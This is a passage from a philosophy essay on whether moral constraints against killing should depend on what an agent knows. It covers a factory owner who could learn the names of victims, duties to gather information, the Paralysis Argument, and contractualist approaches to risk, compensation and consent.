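They recommend replacing such caps with penalties that match the losses society suffers. If the owner had to pay a fixed charge for each death, the expected charge would be the same with or without the list, so the owner would have no reason to avoid the list. But a fixed charge puts a price on a death, and an owner with enough money could kill ten named people. An infinite penalty would restore the prohibition without rewarding ignorance, but it would also forbid any act with the slightest chance of killing someone. A constraint that tolerates diffuse risks and forbids killing known victims has to depend on beliefs, and that dependence creates the reason to avoid the list.

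### Why a duty to look is hard to derive

Holly Smith (2014) argues in *The Subjective Moral Duty to Inform Oneself before Acting* that duty-based theories have trouble explaining a duty to find out, such as a duty for the owner to run the query, if they make duties depend on what the agent believes. The knowledge-relative view of constraints is one of these theories. (Holly Smith is not the Smith who wrote about the two skiers.)

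Such a theory could include a separate duty to gather information, but it is hard to say what the duty would require. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) notes that a duty to question all one's beliefs seems like poor advice, and that a duty to reflect "to some reasonable degree" is too vague to help.

The duty to look might instead derive from the agent's other duties, as a promise to meet someone at the airport creates a duty to leave home in time. Smith argues that this fails too. *Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information* (Swenson 2016) describes Smith's main example, in which a manager, Claire, must lay off one of two employees. Justice requires Claire to lay off whichever she believes is less productive. If she has no idea, she should lay off the more recent recruit, Max. Claire has no idea now but could easily find out.

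Claire clearly should find out which employee is less productive. But if her duties depend on her beliefs, she will have a duty to lay off the less productive employee if she finds out and a duty to lay off Max if she doesn't, and she would fulfil either one. Smith thinks there is no merit in creating a weightier duty just to fulfil it. Suppose one friend asks Devon to look after a cat, another asks him to look after a goldfish, and each could find someone else. Breaking a promise to look after the cat would be worse, but that doesn't mean he has to choose the cat. Keeping a promise avoids a wrong but has no further merit, and Smith says the same of fulfilling duties that come from learning something. So Claire does equally well whether or not she finds out, and the theory can't explain why she should.

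The solvent owner fits this argument almost perfectly. An owner who looks acquires a duty to close the factory and fulfils it, while one who doesn't look never acquires the duty, so neither violates a constraint that applies only to known victims.

Swenson replies that Claire falls short of an ideal of justice if she lays off Max without checking, whereas Devon falls short of no ideal by choosing the goldfish. He also considers a mother, Daisy, whose child is seriously ill. If Daisy looks for the best clinic, she will find that it is far away, and she will have to break a promise to give a lecture. Swenson thinks she should look anyway, because her duty to her child matters more. Like the owner, Daisy knows that the information will force her to give something up.

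It is hard to say what ideal the owner would fall short of by not looking. If the ideal is that nobody should die from the solvent, the owner falls short of it by running the factory, whether or not the victims' names are known. If the ideal is not to kill anyone known to be a victim, an owner who never looks meets it. Swenson finds the ideals by asking which choices seem regrettable, so his method can't settle a dispute about whether not looking is regrettable.

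Lee-Stronach argues in *Duty and Ignorance* that decision theory solves Smith's problem more simply. Suppose laying off the wrong employee has a value of −1 and laying off the right one 0. If both employees are equally likely to be the less productive, choosing now has an expected value of about −0.5. Making enquiries that are 99 per cent accurate before choosing raises this to about −0.01, so the manager should make them.

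Lee-Stronach's calculation works because laying off the wrong employee is bad whether or not the manager knows it. On the knowledge-relative view, the wrong of killing depends on what the killer knows. If running the factory counts as −1 for each death whatever the owner knows, the owner already expects −10 and doesn't need the list. If each death counts only when the owner knows who the victims are, looking at the list can create a loss but never prevent one. So the calculation can support a duty to look only if the wrong exists before anyone looks.

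### How people use ignorance

Experiments suggest that people take advantage of ignorance even when no rule rewards them for it. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Kuang, Dana and Weber used a game in which one player divides money with another who has no say. According to Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), the player could take $6 and leave $1 for the other person, or take $5 and leave $5. Most players chose the equal split, which many researchers had taken as evidence that people value fairness.

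When the experimenters then allowed players to leave the effect of their choice uncertain, for themselves or for the person affected, players were significantly less generous. In another version, two players chose at once, and a third person lost out only if both made the selfish choice. Each player was then much more likely to choose selfishly.

Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the experiment under double-blind conditions, with controls for other explanations. Players could again click a button, at no cost, to avoid learning how their choice affected the other person. They chose not to know, and were less fair as a result. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* reports that people also find it much easier to keep a biased belief when everyone around them shares it. This may apply to a company whose managers would all rather not see a list of likely victims.

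These choices involved only a few dollars, and leaving a stranger with $1 hardly violates a constraint. But they suggest that an owner could find reasons not to run the query without having done the calculation with the cap.

### Wilful ignorance in law

The law can give people a further motive not to find out. Pozzi and colleagues distinguish negligence, failing to take the care a prudent person would take, from recklessness, knowingly exposing others to a risk. Recklessness usually carries the heavier penalty, so someone who expects bad news may be legally safer not knowing.

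Criminal courts in common-law countries limit this tactic through the doctrine of wilful ignorance, also called wilful blindness. In a typical case, a courier strongly suspects that a suitcase contains drugs and deliberately avoids looking inside. The court may treat the courier as having known.

The doctrine doesn't transfer easily to the solvent owner. The courier already suspects the very fact that looking would confirm. The owner has no suspicion about Alice in particular, and gives her the same 1 in 100,000 risk as everyone else. If we treat the owner as knowing whatever they strongly suspected, we credit them only with knowing that ten people will die, which they knew already. To treat them as knowing the names, we would have to credit them with knowing everything a query would have revealed.

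### Counting what the agent could have learned

One way to do so is to let a constraint cover whatever the agent could have learned with reasonable effort. Ordinary morality has a similar requirement. Pongiglione (2021), in *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know*, gives the example of a driver who should check behind the car before reversing. The obligation to look derives from the obligation not to hurt anyone. Vanderheiden (2016), in *The Obligation to Know*, thinks people have a duty to learn about their part in harmful practices, but that this duty is limited because nobody can process all the information available about distant harms. A predictor that can process much more information would presumably have a more extensive duty.

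This rule removes the owner's reason to avoid the query. The owner already knows that any list would contain ten names, so the factory must close whether or not the owner runs the query.

But an owner who wants to keep running the factory could avoid buying the forecaster, or could store the medical records in a form that is expensive to match to names. The rule would have to cover these decisions too, and specify how much each company should invest in its ability to foresee harm.

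It is also unclear what makes a cost reasonable. The standard can't be the list's value to the owner, which is −49,900 under the cap. It also can't be the query's value to the residents beforehand, because if the query only leads to the factory closing, each of them loses 0.05 to avoid an expected loss of 0.0001. The query looks worth paying for only from the point of view of the ten people who would turn out to be on the list. An ex post contractualist already takes that point of view and would close the factory anyway. An ex ante contractualist needs some other reason to adopt it here.

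### Treating the decision not to look as a wrong

Another approach keeps the constraint tied to what the agent knows but separately judges the agent's decision not to look. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, most philosophers think that ignorance doesn't excuse people who are to blame for being ignorant. If John starts a treadmill without realising that Mary is standing on it, he may not be to blame for her fall, unless he is to blame for not noticing her.

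*Another thought on consequentializing* (Pruss, 2022) offers an explanation of constraints that might also cover the solvent case. Pruss asks why knowingly breaking a constraint is awful when a small risk of breaking it is tolerable, and guesses that constraints forbid people to set their will against a basic good such as an innocent life. An owner who avoids the list so as to be free to carry on may have done something close to that, unlike an owner who never thought of running the query, although the same ten people die in both cases.

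An ex ante contractualist can't easily condemn the decision, however. If learning the names could only lead to closing the factory, the strongest complaint against not looking is 0.0001, while the strongest complaint against looking is 0.05, which is 500 times as large. Not looking is therefore in every resident's interest at the time. The plan also meets Frick's requirement that each step be justifiable when the agent takes it. The owner can justify to everyone the choice not to run the query, and can then justify to everyone the choice to run the factory, because nobody has been identified.

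If the owner could move the ten away, however, running the query would reduce each resident's expected loss from 0.0001 to 0.00001, so the ex ante view would require it. This duty to look is sensible, but it doesn't cover the case where the owner can't move them, which is the case that made such a duty seem necessary.

It is also hard to say how serious a wrong it is not to look. If it is much less serious than knowingly killing ten people, an agent can commit the lesser wrong to avoid the greater one. If it is equally serious, the owner's ignorance of the names makes no moral difference, and the rule is in effect the one based on what the agent could have learned.

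### Tying the constraint to knowledge the agent can't control

Whether an act falls under a constraint depends on some body of knowledge, which we can call the constraint's *index*. So far the index has been what the agent knows or could learn. We could instead choose an index that the agent can't change by refusing to find out, such as the best forecast anyone could make, or all the facts that are already settled.

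If the index is the best forecast anyone could make, an owner with no access to a forecaster might break a constraint because a laboratory on another continent could name the victims. The owner couldn't check which acts were permitted, so even if we excused the owner from blame, the rule would be little use in deciding what to do. If the index is all the settled facts, as on Steuwer's view, the solvent was forbidden from the beginning and prediction makes no difference to what the owner may do.

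An index could also be too small. If it contained only what an ordinary person could find out, a predictor that already had the names of the ten people it was about to kill would be allowed to disregard those names, which is hard to accept.

The table shows what each version implies for the factory.

| Constraint depends on | Nobody could name the ten | Others could, but the owner can't afford it | The owner could look for free but doesn't | The owner has the list |
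|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner knows | Open | Open | Open | Closed |
| What the owner knows, with a separate wrong of not looking | Open | Open | Open, though not looking may be wrong | Closed |
| What the owner could learn at reasonable cost | Open | Open | Closed | Closed |
| The best forecast anyone could make | Open | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| All settled facts | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |

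Counting what the owner could learn at reasonable cost fits ordinary judgments best, because we blame an owner who could look for free and excuse one who can't afford to. But the constraint would then depend on the price of information, so a capable predictor's obligations would grow whenever queries became cheaper.

### Reasons not to look

Sometimes an agent has good reasons for not finding out who will be harmed. To identify the ten, the forecaster might need the genomes of a million people who never agreed to share them. Lee-Stronach considers a version of the layoff case in which the manager could learn who is less productive only by violating the employees' privacy, and suggests that such enquiries might not serve justice at all. The residents may not want the results either. *What Do People Want to Know?* (2021) describes surveys in eleven countries, which found that substantial percentages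 of people don't want information even when it bears on their health.

However, privacy gives the owner a reason not to open the list, but no reason to run the factory. If the constraint covers what the owner could have learned, the owner can close the factory without opening the list.

Impartiality is a better reason for choosing not to know. Suppose the owner must use one of two solvents to make an essential medicine. Each would kill a different ten residents, and the owner can run a query to identify the victims of only one. If the owner learns the names of solvent A's victims, the strongest ex ante complaint against A rises to 10, while the strongest against B remains 0.0001, so the owner must use B. If the owner runs the query for B instead, the owner must use A. The choice of query therefore determines which ten people die. This is a version of the second lottery that Rüger objects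 to. An owner who ran neither query and tossed a coin would give both groups the same chance of survival.

If the owner could open both files, there would be ten full complaints on each side and the coin toss would again be fair. The unfairness comes from opening only one file, and real forecasts are usually one-sided in this way. A genetic test may identify people who will react to a drug, while nobody can say whom a car will hit. An agent that protected identified victims more strongly would tend to shift harm from people whose fate is easy to predict to everyone else.

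The owner could avoid this by looking at whatever information is available and giving the names no weight in choosing between the solvents. But a human owner might be unable to ignore a neighbour's name on one of the lists, and so would have a reason to leave both files closed.

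## How an agent that knows its victims could still act

If a constraint forbids every act that will kill someone the agent can name, an agent that opened every file might be permitted to do almost nothing. The solvent kills ten people who live near the factory, but ordinary acts also change who dies, mostly long afterwards, and a perfect predictor could name those people too.

### The Paralysis Argument

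In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) raise a version of this worry about human beings, who can name almost none of the people their acts will affect. Their example is someone who drives to the supermarket to buy milk. The car slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child later that day. A difference of milliseconds is likely to change which of some 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. Everything that child does is partly a result of the drive. The child will also affect when other people conceive, so the changes spread over the generations. A single drive may not alter any conception, but MacAskill and Mogensen think the chance is large enough for their argument.

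Some of the new people will be in car crashes. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and 3 in every 1,000 accidents are fatal, so about one motorist in a hundred is in a fatal accident at some point. In the long run the drive therefore leads to deaths, but it presumably prevents about as many, because some drivers who would have killed someone are never born. The totals might run into the thousands or even millions.

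The argument then goes as follows:

1. Almost any act changes which people will exist.
2. Those people will kill some who would have lived and save some who would have died, and the agent has no reason to expect more of one than of the other.
3. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing it, and stronger than reasons to do good.
4. So the deaths an act causes outweigh the deaths it prevents, and the agent should do as little as possible.

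Believers in constraints accept step 3. Suppose you are driving to a beach to save five people from the tide, and you can get there in time only by running over someone on a narrow path. Most people think you must let the five drown.

If a drive causes N deaths and prevents N others, and each death caused counts k times as much as each death prevented, the balance is N − kN = −(k − 1)N. If the driver stays at home, about as many people die and survive, but the driver merely allows this, so the deaths and survivals cancel out. The case against driving therefore grows with N, and the benefit of getting milk can't outweigh it.

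The calculation would fail if doing good also counted k times as much as allowing good to happen. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with a case in which you can use your one vial of medicine to save one person, or let someone else use it to save five people you can't reach. You should clearly let the five be saved, so doing good yourself doesn't have that extra weight.

MacAskill and Mogensen regard the conclusion as absurd and think that believers in constraints must give something up. But sitting still may not count as doing nothing. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you lie there until she suffocates, you seem to have killed her. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett's account implies that a motionless person brings about whatever happens only because they stay still. If he is right, every option might involve killing someone, and a predictor bound by a constraint would need some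 other way to choose. MacAskill and Mogensen doubt his account, though they are somewhat unsure whether their argument supports immobility.

### An equal chance of gain and loss

One reply is that the drive makes nobody's prospects worse. For any given person, it is as easy to imagine a chain of events in which the drive kills them as one in which it saves them. If Alice has the same chance p of being killed as of being saved, her expected change on Rüger's scale is 10p − 10p = 0, and the driver gains some milk. Nobody could then reasonably object.

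This reply depends on ignorance. Some people will die because of the drive, and their expected losses come to zero only because nobody can tell who they are. A perfect predictor would know that Alice will lose 10 and Bob will gain 10, so it couldn't tell Alice that the drive was in her interest.

The reply requires that nobody be worse off in prospect at all, so even a poor forecast would defeat it if Alice's chance of dying exceeded her chance of being saved by one in a billion. An ex ante contractualist could still ignore that imbalance, because a complaint of 0.00000001 is presumably weaker than the driver's complaint about having no milk, but couldn't ignore a complaint of 10.

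MacAskill and Mogensen reject the reply for humans too, based on a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A community considers buying an ambulance with an on-board AI that will prevent it from braking for a pedestrian if stopping would cause a greater number of patients inside to die. Everyone is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, so buying the ambulance improves everyone's prospects. But MacAskill and Mogensen think it would be wrong for the community to buy it, for the same reason that it would be wrong to run over the person on the path.

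Frick suggests that a machine standing in for a human driver must obey the same constraints as the driver. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that buying the ambulance would seem just as wrong if the law required all vehicles to drive themselves, so that no machine was standing in for anybody. A community that could predict accidents would have a simpler reason not to buy it, because it would know at the time of purchase whom the ambulance would kill.

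Foresight can also permit an act that constraints would otherwise rule out. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a pair of enchanted dice. Rolling them earns a dollar and either saves a life or kills someone. A human who accepts constraints shouldn't roll them, but an agent that could foresee the result would roll whenever the dice were going to save a life. The drive to the supermarket, however, is more like a thousand rolls that the agent must make together or not at all. If each is equally likely to kill or save, the chance that all thousand save someone is about 1 in 10^301.

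### Fried and ordinary risks

The philosopher James Lenman holds that we should ordinarily disregard effects that even an ideally conscientious human couldn't foresee. This might excuse a human driver from worrying about deaths that a trip will cause in a hundred years, but it wouldn't excuse a predictor that foresees those deaths.

The problem also arises for risks close at hand. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried claims that principles that refuse to add up different people's interests work only for a few odd cases. She says that, applied to ordinary, socially useful conduct that imposes some risk of bodily harm on others, they "would rule out all action".

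Fried argues for this claim by considering both kinds of complaint. If complaints are ex ante, each person will usually prefer the principle that is best on average, and contractualism ends up close to the aggregation it was supposed to replace. If they are ex post, the unlucky person can "peek ahead" at the outcome and reject almost any principle. Fried says few of us would volunteer to die so that other people could avoid chicken pox, have a new bridge or see another twenty minutes of a World Cup match.

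She thinks that in real life people rarely or never know the outcome before they choose, and that we typically lack the information to say whose risks differ from the average. A perfect predictor would have both kinds of knowledge, so it couldn't justify its choice by appealing to people's prospects.

"All action" is too strong, however, if we count only near and direct effects. A single trip to the shops is very unlikely to kill anyone on the road, and a predictor could usually confirm before setting out that it wouldn't. The predictor would be freer than a human who had to avoid every risk. The difficulty would arise for a ministry deciding whether to allow driving at all. MacAskill and Mogensen give a figure of about 100 road deaths a day in the United States, so a ministry with perfect foresight would have a list of some 36,500 names for each year.

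### Harm through other people's choices

Most of the deaths in the Paralysis Argument come about through other people's actions. The person who buys milk doesn't hit anyone, and the driver who does may not be born for decades. Warren Quinn, a philosopher who defended the distinction between doing and allowing harm, suggested that the distinction might not cover harms that are remote from our actions and more directly the result of someone else's wrongdoing.

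Such an exemption does not depend on what the agent knows, so in principle a predictor could use it too. But it becomes much less attractive once the agent knows what other people will do. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and Altruistic Longtermism* describes a case in which you cut off a driver called Eric in traffic, unaware that he is on his way to rob a bank. He arrives a few minutes late and the robbery goes differently. Nobody would blame you for that, but most people would if you had known that the delay would lead Eric to shoot a cashier who would otherwise have been at lunch.

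MacAskill and Mogensen make a similar point about an arms trader who could sell weapons to a brutal dictator, knowing the dictator will use them to murder civilians. The trader should refuse, even though a competitor will make the sale. We seem to excuse people for what others do largely because they couldn't have known about it.

The exemption also covers too little. A motorist who kills someone in a moment of inattention hasn't chosen to do so, and the solvent's vapour reaches its victims without depending on anyone else's choices.

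A commenter on the forum post would instead define causing more narrowly, so that an act causes an event only if it makes that sort of event more likely. By this definition, my parents' marriage caused my birth but my mother's schoolteacher didn't, even though I might not exist without that teacher. The definition excludes nearly all the remote effects of a human's drive to the supermarket. It excludes none of a perfect predictor's unless the probabilities are objective, because the predictor is certain that Alice will die if it drives and won't if it stays at home.

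### Forbidding only intended harm

A constraint might forbid only harm that the agent intends, either as an end or as a means. The surgeon intends to cut up the patient, whereas the factory owner merely foresees that residents will die. Learning the residents' names doesn't change what the owner intends, so this constraint would still allow the owner to act even if the owner could predict perfectly who will die.

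It survives because it permits so much. On the way to the beach, you have no wish to hurt the person on the path and would be delighted if she got out of the way, yet most people think you may not run her over. The owner could release the vapour with the ten names on the desk and say the same. A constraint on intended harm alone gives those ten people no protection, so a believer in constraints would escape paralysis by abandoning the residents as well. (Scanlon himself came to reject the idea that intentions determine whether an act is permissible.)

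### Large enough benefits

The forum post challenges the Paralysis Argument by appealing to the common view among believers in constraints that constraints give way when enough good is at stake. If it is wrong to kill one person to save three but right to kill one to save billions, an act's permissibility depends on how its benefits compare with its harms. The post argues that MacAskill and Mogensen don't show that everyday acts fail this comparison. Having a child also changes who will live in every later generation, and few believers in constraints think having a child is wrong. The post adds that benefits may vastly exceed harms, since many people live long and mostly pain-free lives.

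A threshold of this kind doesn't depend on who the victims are, so it still applies when the agent can name them. But everyday acts probably can't reach it. Many of the benefits in the post's comparison go to people the act brings into existence, and having ten happy children doesn't entitle anyone to kill a neighbour. If we count only deaths caused and prevented, an ordinary act saves about one person for each person it kills, and even saving five people wouldn't justify killing one on the way to the beach.

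A perfect predictor could do slightly better by choosing when to drive. Suppose that a drive at any given time causes about a million deaths in the long run and prevents about a million, all independently. The two totals would typically differ by about 1,400, and the best of a thousand departure times would probably save over 4,000 more people than it killed. But the predictor would still kill almost a million people to save just over a million, or about 1.005 people saved for each death. A threshold based only on the net number saved would allow that, which is a good reason to prefer one based on the ratio.

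MacAskill and Mogensen's preferred solution also relies on very large benefits. They think people may act if they aim to improve the long-term future as a whole, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction, although this would leave them little time for anything else. The forum post objects that an act that makes a long human future more likely also leads to many more harms, so a constraint should forbid it by MacAskill and Mogensen's own reasoning. A predictor could at least tell which acts would improve the future, but it would also know whom those acts would kill.

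### Justifying practices instead of acts

Some contractualists avoid the problem by asking whether people can reject a whole practice, such as aviation, rather than each flight. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) discusses an example from Rahul Kumar. Jeb is an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a busy flight path, and he loses his left arm when debris falls on him. Ten million people live under flight paths without benefiting from them, and each has a 1 in a million chance of such an injury over a lifetime, so we can expect about ten injuries. Kumar thinks we can justify commercial aviation to all of them if airlines take due care and anyone injured by debris has a claim to compensation.

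James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, also judges principles by their expected outcomes. One of his examples is exempting ambulances from traffic rules. Speeding ambulances put everyone at some risk, but each of us has a good chance of needing one. Under the exemption, a driver whose moment of carelessness kills someone can still justify having set out at speed, but not the carelessness.

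This works less well for an agent that knows who will lose. A dispatcher who knew that the next ambulance would kill Maria at a junction couldn't tell her that she stood a good chance of benefiting from the trip. James's view supports this, because he thinks the principles that apply to agents depend on what they are in a position to know. The risk of killing someone on one trip to the store may be too small for a driver to consider, but the same risk over thousands of trips may matter to a regulator who can see the pattern, and a predictor can also see the individual victims.

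A defender of practices might insist on the same rule for everybody, so that a predictor could send out ambulances on the same terms as a human. Contractualists do assess principles from generic standpoints, such as that of someone living under a flight path. But Zameska argues that these standpoints only help us consider people we can't identify, and have no moral importance of their own. An airline that knows the debris will hit Jeb doesn't need a generic standpoint to represent him.

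Kumar's version adapts better because it requires due care. An airline does not take due care if it sends a plane over Jeb's field when it knows debris will hit him. It can keep flying in general, but it has to make an exception whenever it knows a flight will injure someone.

Sometimes no exception is possible, because holding back the ambulance would let patients die. Endörfer suggests that an ex post contractualist could then compare the number of deaths. If speeding ambulances can be expected to kill one person and ambulances that obey the traffic rules would let two patients die, the strongest complaints on each side are equal, and the second patient's death breaks the tie in favor of speeding. This reasoning would also hold if everyone knew the three names. But it treats running Maria over as no worse than letting a patient die, and people who believe in constraints deny that.

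### Losses offset by other gains

A person who is harmed by one act may benefit from others, so perhaps an agent should ask only whether anyone loses overall. Suppose a hundred factories like the solvent owner's each benefit every resident by 0.05. A resident who loses 0.5 because of one factory still gains overall. A perfect predictor could choose a combination of projects that left nobody worse off, which a human could not guarantee.

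This doesn't work for deaths. If each factory also kills ten different people, the survivors gain 5 and the thousand people killed lose 10. Adding factories wouldn't make up for their loss, because dead people can't benefit from cheap medicine, and the predictor would know who all of them are.

There is also a moral objection to offsetting. A doctor who saved a patient's life last year may not kill that patient this year, even though the patient is better off for having met the doctor. Similarly, some of the people a drive kills may owe their existence to the driver's earlier drives, but parents aren't allowed to kill their children just because the children wouldn't otherwise exist. Offsetting seems acceptable when the gains and losses belong to one arrangement that a person could have agreed to, such as a system of traffic rules, but a named person who will die from it is unlikely to agree.

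### Ten people to protect instead of a million

None of these escapes lets an owner who knows the ten names use the solvent without also giving up on protecting those ten people. But the owner has options besides running the factory as before or closing it, since protecting the ten may be quite inexpensive once the owner knows who they are.

Suppose a $2,000 air filter in a resident's home would make the vapour harmless, and moving a resident out of the area costs $300,000. As before, the first forecast identified 1,000 carriers of a genetic marker and the second identified the ten victims.

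| | People to protect | Cost of filters | Cost of moving people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any forecast | 1,000,000 | $2 billion | $300 billion |
| After the first forecast | 1,000 | $2 million | $300 million |
| After the second forecast | 10 | $20,000 | $3 million |

In the version of the example based on Broome's puzzle, each resident would accept $50 for the risk, or $50 million in total. At that price, neither measure is worth buying for the whole population. Filters become worthwhile once the owner knows who the carriers are, and moving people does once the owner has the ten names. So even with only the first forecast, which identifies no victim, the owner can save all ten lives if a precaution is cheap enough.

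A warning is even less of a burden. If the owner tells Alice that she will die if she stays, she can do something about it, whereas a million people told that ten of them will die can do little except leave. As Endörfer notes, Scanlon thinks a person's choice to face a risk typically affects what we owe them only if that choice could have made the harm more likely. A personal warning gives Alice a good deal of choice in that sense, while a general one gives her very little.

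With drugs and vaccines, the agent can often exempt the people who would be harmed, as doctors exempt carriers of the abacavir variant. It can't do this for the doomed children in Mass Vaccination. Exemptions also don't solve the Paralysis Argument, because a taxi that takes Alice out of the area delays other drivers, which changes which children they conceive and so who dies later. Exemptions work when an agent can identify a few victims and reach them without creating many more.

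### Compensation before and after the harm

Endörfer mainly discusses compensation, the other part of Kumar's proposal. Yunmeng Cai, another contractualist, holds that people may impose a risk only with a guarantee that compensation will reasonably reduce the harm to its victims. Endörfer accepts a similar requirement but argues that an ex ante contractualist can't justify it in many cases.

Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for losing an arm. The airline could pay that sum to each person injured by debris, or pay 50 cents in advance to each of the ten million people at risk and nothing afterwards. Each scheme has an expected cost of $5 million, and beforehand each is worth 50 cents to every person at risk. If the airline raises the advance payment to a dollar, everyone at risk who isn't especially risk-averse should prefer the dollar. Jeb then loses his arm and gets only the dollar in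 compensation, which Endörfer calls callous.

He considers several defences. People at risk might fear ending up without help, or might dislike gambling, but a slightly larger advance payment would make up for that. Everyone might also have a duty to help Jeb once he is injured. If that duty is worth $500,000 to him, the ex post view can permit air travel too, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage, that it forbids less. If the duty covers only a trip to hospital, the result is still callous.

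Endörfer's objection disappears for a perfect predictor. Jeb's prospect under the advance payment is a dollar and the certain loss of an arm, so he can reject the scheme before the plane takes off, and only a payment of $500,000 would satisfy him. (An airline that knew this would do better to ask him to stay indoors that morning.)

Death is different because no payment makes up for it. When a practice kills people, Endörfer thinks the ex post view generally forbids it, unless forbidding it would cause comparable harm to more people. He is willing to accept that planes perhaps shouldn't fly over people's homes.

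Knowing the victims' names helps most here, because the agent can then replace a harm that money can't repair with one that it can. Suppose moving house is a loss of 1 for each of the ten, and losing the cheap medicine is a loss of 0.05 for each resident. Without compensation, Alice's complaint is twenty times as strong as any resident's, so a contractualist would still close the factory. But if the owner buys her a comparable house and pays her well, her loss could fall below 0.05, and the factory could stay open. The $3 million comes to $3 for each resident, so they would have little to object to.

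Compensation doesn't excuse every harm. Endörfer gives the example of someone who aims a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at another person's legs, pulls the trigger and then pays for the damage. This is wrong even if the payment is generous, because of the way it treats the victim. An owner who turned up with a removal van and a cheque would also be treating Alice badly, even if she ended up no worse off.

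### Consent and refusal

The owner could instead ask for Alice's agreement. Getting everyone's consent is realistic only when few people have to give it. If each resident independently has a 99 per cent chance of agreeing to a reasonable offer, the chance that ten people all agree is about 90 per cent. For the 1,000 carriers it is about 1 in 23,000, and for a million people it is effectively zero. An owner who knows who the few victims will be may therefore be able to get all the consent the project needs, which would be practically impossible if everyone at risk had to agree.

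Before the forecast, no single resident could stop the factory, but now any of the ten could by refusing to move. Suppose the medicine is worth $100 to each resident, or $100 million in total. If three of the ten hold out for $40 million each, their demands total $120 million, which is more than the medicine is worth. The factory closes, a million people lose the medicine and the three get nothing.

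Alice may also refuse to move for reasons unrelated to money, such as wanting to die in the house where she was born. If the owner then runs the factory anyway, her refusal isn't consent to being killed. She had a chance to leave, but she needed to leave only because of the owner, and someone who refuses to hand a wallet to an armed robber also had a chance to avoid being shot.

Forcing Alice to move and compensating her fully is a better option, at least for a government. She would lose her home but not her life, and governments already take people's houses to build roads. How acceptable this is presumably depends on what the medicine does. The case for removing her is strong if it saves lives, but if it only spares people a mild inconvenience, her wish to stay is the stronger claim and the million people will have to go without the medicine.

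### When protecting named people harms others

Protecting the people on the list may put others in danger. If an airline can foresee where debris will fall in Jeb's county but not in the next one, it can avoid having identified victims by sending all its planes over the next county. The number of injuries might stay the same, but the victims would be people the airline can't name. This repeats Rüger's second lottery, except that the airline also profits from the move, which is another reason for concern.

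Less selfish precautions can have similar effects. Warning one person may expose another to the harm, as when Carol stays at home and the car hits Dan instead. If the solvent owner can reduce the danger to the ten only by venting the vapour at night, the owner should check who will breathe it then.

Closing the factory can also lead to deaths elsewhere. Suppose a competitor without a forecaster starts making the same medicine with the same solvent in another town, where it will kill another ten people. The competitor can't name them, so on the knowledge-relative view it breaks no constraint. The first owner is like an arms trader who refuses a sale that someone else will make, except that the competitor isn't unscrupulous. If only the best-informed companies have to stop, production will tend to move to companies that know less. The first owner could counter this by sending the competitor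 a forecast naming the ten people, because the competitor would then have to protect them or close as well.
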